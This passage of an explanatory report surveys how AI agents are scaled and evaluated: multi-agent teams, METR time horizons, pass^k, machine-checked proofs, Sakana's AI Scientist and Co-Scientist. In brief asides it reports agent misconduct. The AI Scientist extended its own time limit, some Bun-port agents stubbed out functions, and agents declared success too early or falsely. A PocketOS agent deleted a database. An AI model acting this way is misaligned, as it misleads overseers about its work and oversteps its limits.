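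Other comparisons had similar results. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of one older model hold a discussion, and kept the length of the text constant. Accuracy in algebra rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The larger of these changes was only six answers out of 51, which could be chance. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a simulation in which models advised a Mars rover. Giving terrain, risk and mission planning to separate agents made the decisions slower and more expensive, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

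### Larger teams with larger budgets

Teams can do better than single agents when each extra agent brings its own budget, though not always by much. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on Terminal-Bench without holding compute equal. With GPT-5 mini, one agent solved 29.6% of tasks, three solved 34.1% and five solved 34.8%. The five agents wrote more than twice as much text as the single agent. Seven agents solved only 31.5%, largely because they ran out of time on about 50 of the 89 tasks. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, extra agents made almost no difference. The experiment didn't give the single agent the five-agent budget, for instance by letting it check and redo its work, so we can't tell whether it would have improved as much.

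Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, examined teams of 1 to 32 agents that built small web applications, such as a shop or a library catalogue. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, which Wu and colleagues call the optimum, but the total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew. For example, if one agent uses 10,000 tokens and eight use 5,000 each, the number per agent halves but the total quadruples. This part of the study didn't measure the quality of the applications, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

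Wu and colleagues then designed a team with a coordinator and specialists that rarely message one another, and compared it with Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required features on average, while Claude Code completed 82.0% with about the same number of tokens. The team took longer, 214.5 seconds against 159.7, mostly because of one slow application. With only five applications, the difference in completed features is weak evidence about which is better.

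### Why the large projects used teams anyway

These studies are mostly about how to get the best results from a given amount of computing, but Cursor and Carlini wanted to finish very large programs quickly and were willing to spend more.

A team of agents can finish a job sooner than one agent even if it does more work in total. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, while ten agents need 150 hours of work between them because of messages and conflicts. The team finishes in 15 hours, but an experiment that stops each side after 100 hours of total work would find a third of the team's job undone. A company that needs the program quickly would still choose the team. Carlini's 16 agents took two weeks, and one agent running the same sessions one after another could have needed up to 32 weeks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a team may use more computing to finish faster, but their comparison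 doesn't count the time saved.

The programs were also far too big for one agent's context. Bun had more than half a million lines of code, while an attempt in the study by Kim and colleagues used a few thousand tokens. Tran and Kiela's argument about an agent with the full text therefore doesn't apply. Even a single agent would have lost information, because it would have had to work from its own earlier notes and summaries.

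The problem seen in PlanCraft also occurs in large projects. Extra agents did not help Carlini while his team had only the Linux kernel to work on and could not divide it.

About ten months after Yan's essay, Cognition softened its advice, saying that the field had changed and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), Cognition now allows extra agents to do research or review, as long as only one agent writes.

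Anthropic has gone further by letting all 64 agents on the Bun port write code at the same time. Yan's objection applied less there because the old program and Sumner's rulebook had already settled most of the small decisions that agents might have made differently. Cursor's browser had no earlier version to copy, and its planners sometimes made conflicting decisions, much as Yan had warned.

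## How often agents succeed, and how often they succeed again

The experiments with teams and single agents scored each arrangement by the share of tasks it completed. That share means little unless we know how hard the tasks were, and it doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task once would complete it again. METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, and a score called pass^k measures how often it can repeat a success.

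### METR's time horizon

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates. Each agent then makes several attempts at every task, each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results:

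p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The gap between the two horizons therefore depends on the steepness, β. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 6 hours when β is 2 and 3 hours when β is 1. According to figures in METR's (2026) review of its own method, Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Carlini's compiler, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026 but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6.

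Part of that gap comes from the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had only improved. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

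Even an 80% success rate is far too low for many purposes. With Opus 4.6's numbers, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is too unreliable to take literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the strongest models had few tasks left to fail. The rate of growth is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a large systematic error in the completion times could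 change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. By May 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about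 a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### The same agents on a company's own work

Agents do much worse on the work that researchers at AI companies give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents perform inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs, but agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

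*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts such data into horizons. Its ratios imply that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9. Extrapolations of METR's chart to September's best models gave 26.7 hours, more than 100 times as long.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index of ability, not measured by METR. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody can do a fifth of the tasks at every length, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%.

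But METR's own description of its tasks would lead us to expect a large gap. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times came from people who were new to them. METR compares its time horizon to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in that time. An employee who already knows the code would need less time for the same task, and much of the work in a company depends on earlier conversations that an agent hasn't seen.

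### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts at two-hour tasks might always solve half of the tasks and never the others, or it might have an even chance on each. METR found that agents are in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a score that separates these cases. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

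C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten attempts, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 80%.

Programmers more often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders. In this invented example, both agents succeed in 90% of attempts:

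| Agent | Average | All 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | At least 1 of 8 succeeds (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to guard against, provided somebody can recognise those tasks in advance. A company can find them by testing, then give them to a person or block them. If an agent fails at random, there are no particular tasks to reassign or block, and it may fail today at a task it completed yesterday.

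The random agent is better, though, if a reliable verifier catches each failure and trying again is easy. Repeated attempts will then nearly always produce a success, whereas the other agent will keep failing the same tasks. Carlini's compiler team worked under roughly those conditions, but PocketOS did not, and its agent's first mistake deleted the database.

Real agents show a mix of both patterns. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks in *τ-bench*. The 2024 model succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt, and 25% of the time it succeeded in all eight attempts. If it had failed at random with the same probability on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the model must have been reliable on some tasks and much worse on others.

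Pass^k is still an average over tasks, so it can hide changes in individual tasks. If an update makes an agent reliable at issuing refunds but unreliable at changing addresses, the score may not change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore tests each task repeatedly under the two conditions being compared and looks for statistically significant gains and losses on each one. This is the same idea as checking new code for regressions.

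### Four parts of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study from Princeton, started from fields such as safety-critical engineering, where failures can kill people, and took four dimensions from their practice:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it runs several times under identical conditions. Pass^k belongs here.
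- Robustness is whether its performance declines gently or collapses when conditions change. The agent at PocketOS went wrong when it met an unexpected login problem.
- Predictability is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. Cursor's first browser agent, which kept announcing success too early, did badly on this.
- Safety is how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

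An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong database every time is perfectly consistent. An agent that often fails but stops and asks for help when it is unsure may be safe enough for work that a more accurate agent shouldn't be given.

The study concludes that making agents more capable doesn't automatically make them more reliable, so researchers have to measure reliability separately. METR's data offer a partial check on whether reliability has kept up with capability. METR reports that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of a little over three doublings, or about a year at the recent pace. On METR's tasks, then, agents can do 80% of the time roughly what the best agents of a year earlier could do 50% of the time.

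That is more encouraging than it may sound, but it covers only success rates on one set of tasks. Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve. An agent's 80% horizon could double without the agent getting any better at noticing its mistakes, and those mistakes could become more destructive because people trusted it with more.

### Freelance projects and code that maintainers would accept

Other researchers compare an agent's work with what a paying client or an experienced colleague would accept. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents freelance projects that professionals had done for pay. In October 2025, the best agent's result was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

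Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting in November 2026, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but even Fable 5.2 failed most projects. How useful it is to a client depends on how consistently it succeeds on the same projects, which pass^k measures. If it always succeeds on the same two fifths, the client can learn which projects to send it, but if its successes are random, somebody has to check all of its work.

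METR (2026) studied whether project maintainers would accept code written by agents. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three well-known Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The programming news site daily.dev puts the average difference between the automatic score and the maintainers' acceptance rate at 24 percentage points. The maintainers rejected changes for reasons that included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure to do the main job.

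Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either, so METR had them review changes written by people and used that acceptance rate as a baseline. For example, if they accepted 80% of the human changes, an agent with a 40% acceptance rate would have an adjusted score of 50%. The result of about one half already includes this adjustment.

METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents had no chance to read comments on a rejected change and try again, as a human programmer would. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the exact fraction is probably out of date. The study also found weaker evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores. Agents that learn to pass tests don't necessarily learn to write code that somebody wants to maintain, as the poor marks for Cursor's browser also suggested.

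Tests can also reject good code. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI found that some tests were too strict because a programmer had written them to check one particular change. Even fair tests may cover little of what customers do, as with the Messages API.

### Failures that these scores miss

A pass-or-fail score is the same for an agent that leaves a typo and one that deletes a customer's records. Tests may also miss rare failures. METR's evaluation of a model involves about 1,000 runs, and a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs would most likely not occur in any of them. Safety-critical fields set targets specifically for the probability of catastrophic failure, and an average success rate is no substitute for them.

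The tests are also weak evidence about agents that work unattended for weeks. Each METR run takes place in a prepared environment with limits on time and tokens. METR points out that a thousand one-hour problems in a row don't make a thousand-hour task, since many people could do them at the same time. That makes sense for measuring difficulty, but an agent left in charge of something may face such a series. If it has a 99% chance of doing each job correctly, and its failures are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 jobs without a mistake. The chance may be lower if an early mistake spoils later jobs, but an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes could still finish with everything in order.

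Work that no program can grade is the hardest to measure. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

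Developers have improved models in coding and mathematics largely by letting them practise on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Training a model this way to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The delay also makes progress difficult to track, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

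## Research that stays on the computer: proofs and machine-learning papers

METR's researchers had to judge the agents' research designs themselves because no program could grade them. Mathematics is far easier to grade, since a program can check a proof step by step. Machine-learning research falls in between. A program can measure how well a new method scores, but a reader usually has to judge whether the method is new and the comparison fair.

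### One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984 about number systems in which a number can factor in more than one way. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, so 6 is always 2 × 3. If we also allow the square root of −5, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of those four factors breaks down further.

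Adding the square root of a negative number to the ordinary fractions produces an imaginary quadratic field. Each such field has a class group, a finite collection of elements that add together like the hours on a clock, or on several clocks at once. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the field, and if it has only one element, factorisation is unique.

DeepMind's case concerns the elements that give zero when five copies are added together. All five elements of a five-hour clock do this, but only zero does on a seven-hour clock. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average number of such elements per field approaches 2 as more fields are included. The average would be 2 if, for example, three quarters of the fields had one such element and a quarter had five.

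Mathematicians proved the matching statement for three in 1971. For five, nobody had been able to show even that the average stayed below some fixed number, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news article about the work. The best earlier bound on the average, from 2000, grew roughly like the fourth root of the fields' size, which is 1,000 for a size of a trillion.

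The proof's central trick can be checked by hand. Suppose 5x = 0, and let y = 2x. Then 2y = 4x = −x. Conversely, if y = 2x and 2y = −x, then 5x = 0. So the agents could replace one condition of degree 5 with two linked conditions of degree 3, the same degree as in the case from 1971. Counting the solutions was still hard, because they lie in a curved seven-dimensional space and large errors hide the main term. The agents used ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about long-run averages, to show that the errors cancel.

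### How the agents worked, and what Carlo Pagano did

The proof came from Cogentic, a multi-agent system that Google Research and Google DeepMind built on an internal version of Gemini 4. In each round, an orchestrator divides the problem into several directions, and independent provers explore them in parallel. Two groups of adversarial reviewers then check the work. One reviews each draft separately, and the other compares the round's drafts to find shared blind spots. Both groups start by assuming that every step is wrong and every citation is fake.

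When the reviewers reject a draft, Cogentic can save a sound intermediate result from it. The system checks the result again and enters it in a permanent ledger, which also records dead ends. A false entry would be a serious case of error amplification, since any later prover might build on it. Neither the orchestrator nor a second agent that advises on the process may guess the answer or favour a line of attack. This rule presumably keeps one agent's early hunch from steering all the provers.

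Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only outside collaborator. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says that Cogentic worked under his guidance. According to 新智元, Cogentic first showed that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, and then that it is bounded. The research team encouraged it to find the exact value, which it did in two more steps. Pagano didn't understand the argument well enough to identify its main idea until then.

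Pagano contributed mostly after that. He understood the proof for five well enough to turn its trick into a general method for any odd prime, and giving this method to the agents made the later proofs possible. Cogentic used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to write a second paper, which shows that a fixed share of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by three. Another DeepMind system, Aletheia2, used the method to improve the known limit for seven.

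### What a proof checker guarantees

Cogentic's reviewers are language models, and such reviewers make mistakes. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for proofs, describes a run in which the prover wrongly reported solving the problem. Two reviewing models found real faults. The third never read the proof because of a technical error, but the harness recorded this as a rejection, so the rejection appeared unanimous. The error did no harm there, but a harness that counted it as an approval could have accepted a false proof.

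Cogentic therefore also translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author states the theorem and writes out the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the whole proof, no matter who wrote it.

Lean can also list the axioms a proof relies on, the statements it accepts without proof. An agent that couldn't prove a difficult step might add it as an axiom, much as some agents on the Bun port replaced difficult functions with stubs. Cogentic's proofs add no axioms of their own.

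People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, regards a mismatch here as a bigger problem than bugs in Lean itself. For example, if a mistake in a definition meant that no number system counted as a quadratic field, a theorem about every quadratic field would be true and easy to prove, but it wouldn't apply to any actual number system.

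A famous theorem may already have an agreed formal statement. A team of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program confirmed that the agents' formal statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A new theorem may have no standard statement, so somebody has to read the formal statement and every new definition it uses. Mathematicians will be able to do this for the Cohen–Lenstra case when DeepMind posts the Lean files, which it has promised to do soon.

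That is still much less work than checking 191 pages of argument. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a project designed to reduce checking in this way. The researchers read only the specification before a run, then trusted any solution that passed the verifier, whichever team of agents had produced it.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In another machine-checked result, a model found the main idea without human help. In 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and must decide whether some setting satisfies them all. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm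 on 16 October using 14 million output tokens, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The running time is 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). The ratio of that exponent to n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c above zero.

An OpenAI model found a similar algorithm at the same time. The formal statement in a Lean proof can differ from the claim in the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the formal statement expresses it correctly. At Anthropic, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's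 AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) adds that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

A proof checker also can't assess whether a theorem is useful or easy to understand. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type save no time on problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The refutation matters for theory because hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, have begun to work out which weaker assumption can replace it. Other people wrote simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed to another a month later.

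### Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tried to automate a whole research project in machine learning. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described the first version in *The AI Scientist*. It started from a small working program, such as one that trains a little language model, and went through five steps:

1. A model proposes ideas for changing the program, and searches a database of papers to discard those that somebody has already published.
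2. A coding agent makes the change and runs the experiment. If the code crashes, the agent gets the error message and tries again.
3. The agent reads the results, plans the next experiment and repeats this up to five times.
4. The model draws graphs and writes a paper, section by section, with citations from another search.
5. An automated reviewer scores the paper using a major conference's guidelines for human reviewers.

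Each paper cost less than $15 to produce. The agent could tell from a crash that its code didn't run, but code can run without crashing and still test the wrong thing. When some experiments took too long, the agent tried to extend its time limit instead of making the code faster.

Sakana tested the automated reviewer on 500 papers that a conference had already accepted or rejected. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored 66% in an earlier experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. The reviewer was therefore about as accurate as people, who often disagree on this task. It read only the paper, so it could not check whether the code did what the paper described.

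### A paper that passed peer review

The second version no longer needed a starting program. It tried many variations of an experiment, dropped the ones that failed and developed the most promising. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test and told the reviewers that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones.

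One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as arranged. It described a training method meant to help models combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the method didn't work. That suited the workshop, which was looking for negative results.

This was a real but modest achievement for 2025. Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger number that the system wrote. Sakana said such workshops usually accept 60% to 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted, compared with one of Sakana's. The company judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepts 20% to 30%.

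Outside researchers Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had looked more closely at the first version in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They found that 5 of the system's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One experiment meant to save energy reported better accuracy but used more computing. The system also presented well-known techniques as new, including training on small batches of data. Its literature search compared keywords, so it could easily miss an old idea under another name.

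Novelty is hard to check for other systems too. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24% of the documents closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing methods. Ordinary reviewers would probably find less copying, because they have less time and aren't looking for it.

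The models behind those papers are now old. Newer systems include ScientistTwo, which the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites, but the strongest result described here for machine-learning research in 2026 is from Anthropic's project on supervising AI. Its agents far outdid two human researchers. They could use a numerical score to check whether each attempt had helped, though the score covered only the experiment it came from. The AI Scientist had no such score for most of its claims.

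### How much trust each result earns

A weak verifier is a bigger problem when agents can make a huge number of attempts. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 10 are sound, and a reviewer judges 65% of each kind correctly. The reviewer will accept six or seven sound papers and about 347 unsound ones, so fewer than one accepted paper in 50 will be sound. If the agents instead write 1,000 proofs in Lean, of which 10 are correct, the checker will accept only those 10. Wrong attempts waste computing time in both cases, but readers may also believe the unsound papers.

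The difference doesn't depend on the model. If Cogentic had released its proof with only its own reviewers' approval, mathematicians would have had good reason not to believe it until they had read it all. A much better model would probably have improved the AI Scientist's papers, but readers would still have had no quick way to tell which were sound.

Researchers can check parts of a machine-learning paper by running the code again or by testing the method on data that the agents never saw, as Cursor did with its hidden tests. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that reviewers detect faults such as selective reporting far better when they get the code and the full record of the experiments as well as the paper. If an agent runs 20 experiments and reports only the best one, its paper may have no visible fault, but the record will include the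 other 19.

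## Co-Scientist and Robin: agents that propose laboratory experiments

To find out whether a drug slows a disease, a biologist has to grow cells, add the drug and measure what happens, rather than run code. This takes days or weeks and uses up materials. Agents can produce far more ideas than a laboratory can test, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. In May 2026, Nature published papers on two multi-agent systems that help with this choice: Google's Co-Scientist, and Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse. Stanford's Biomni and the Virtual Lab are similar systems. In the experiments described here, people did all the bench work, although robots do it in some other projects.

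### How Co-Scientist works

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat leukaemia, and can add limits on what the laboratory is able to do. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that came out 15 months before the Nature paper, describes how the system divides the work among agents. A supervisor agent keeps a queue of tasks, allocates computing to each kind of task, and saves the state of the work so that a run can restart after a fault. The other agents take tasks from the queue. All the agents run on Gemini 2.0, now an old model, with different instructions.

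1. The generation agent searches the web for relevant papers and drafts hypotheses. It also writes imaginary debates between experts, and looks for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they turned out to be true.
2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, much as a journal's referee would. A quick review without web access removes ideas that are clearly flawed or already familiar. The rest get a literature search and a closer check, in which the agent breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each one separately. A false assumption rules out the hypothesis only if the main idea depends on it.
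3. The ranking agent holds a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
4. The evolution agent combines, simplifies or reworks the leading hypotheses. Its versions enter the tournament as new competitors and the originals stay in, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
5. The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Suppose 90% of the reviews of a proposed drug for a brain disease notice that it can't pass from the blood into the brain. After the meta-review, all later reviews should check for this. The same agent writes the final overview for the scientist.

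A further agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps the system to remove duplicates and to match close rivals in the tournament.

### A chess rating for hypotheses

The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. To compare two leading hypotheses, the ranking agent writes a debate of several turns about which is more novel, more likely to be correct and easier to test, and then picks a winner. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn to save computation.

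In the standard Elo system, a hypothesis rated A that meets one rated B has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

After the match, its rating becomes

A + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. If K is 32, a common value in chess, and two newcomers meet at 1200, each has an expected score of one half. The winner goes up to 1216 and the loser down to 1184. A newcomer should beat a hypothesis rated 1600 only once in 11 matches, so it gains 29 points if it wins and loses only 3 if it doesn't.

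These ratings only compare hypotheses with each other, so one would rank first even if all of them were wrong. Gemini 2.0 also writes the hypotheses, the reviews and the debates, so an error in what the model has learned could help a hypothesis at every stage.

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Co-Scientist treated each question as a research goal and produced rated answers, which the researchers sorted into bands of 50 points. Higher bands generally had a larger share of correct answers. To account for differences in difficulty between questions, they also put each question to Gemini 2.0 alone 32 times. Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of the questions.

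The debates can therefore pick out right answers to settled questions, but a judge may do worse on open questions, where the literature may be thin or mistaken.

The rest of the evidence for the ratings is weaker. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones, but this shows only that the system came to produce more of what its own judge preferred. Biomedical experts also compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three ordinary models on 11 research goals the experts had written. They rated Co-Scientist highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Its average rank was also the best, at 2.36, but its lead was small, since the average rank among four systems is 2.5.

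### Leukaemia drugs and liver organoids

Laboratory tests are a better guide, and the table gives the counts for Co-Scientist's.

| Question | Proposals | Chosen by people for testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs with some earlier evidence | 30 | 5 | 3 worked |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | a ranked list | 3 | 1 worked |
| Targets for drugs against liver fibrosis | 15 | 3 | 2 worked |
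| How certain genes spread between bacteria | 5 | none | the top proposal matched an unpublished finding |

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive blood cancer with few good treatments. In the first test, oncologists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates, favouring those that act on several of the processes behind the disease. Laboratory staff then gave leukaemia cells increasing doses of each drug and measured how many survived. Such tests usually report the IC50, the concentration that produces half of the full effect. Binimetinib, which doctors already prescribe for melanoma, had a very low IC50, down to 7 nanomolar.

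One of the other successes was cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after patients died. These tests leave out a lot, including whether a drug is safe for patients. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, and Gottweis and colleagues describe their experiments as a first check before animal studies and clinical trials.

The second leukaemia test was harder because the experts took the top three candidates for which they knew of no laboratory or clinical evidence in this disease. Only KIRA6 worked. It slowed the growth of three types of leukaemia cell, but one type was about 60 times as sensitive as another, with IC50s of 13 and 817 nanomolar. Co-Scientist itself rated the idea as moderately novel, because other researchers had already studied in this leukaemia the protein that KIRA6 blocks, though without using KIRA6.

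To study liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver, the researchers needed a model that resembled a liver more closely than a layer of cells does. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe tiny organoids grown from human stem cells, which contain several kinds of liver cell. They had altered the stem cells so that any cell producing collagen, the main material of scars, would glow. They added a protein that causes scarring, with or without a drug, and photographed the organoids over the following days. They also used a dye to count the cells, so they could tell a drug that prevented scarring from one that just poisoned the cells.

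Co-Scientist's three targets were proteins that affect which genes a cell uses. The team tested them with five drugs. The three that block the protein BRD4 reduced scarring, as did vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks a group of proteins called HDACs. The drug for the third target didn't reduce scarring and was toxic.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. The 91% refers to changes in how the cells' DNA is packed, not to the amount of scarring prevented.

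Unlike the leukaemia tests, this experiment also included a comparison with a scientist's own choices. Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor whose laboratory ran the tests, had picked two other targets from the literature, and drugs against them did not help the organoids. The numbers are too small for two out of three against none out of two to be decisive. If two of five targets work, dividing the five at random into groups of three and two will put both working targets in the group of three 3 times in 10.

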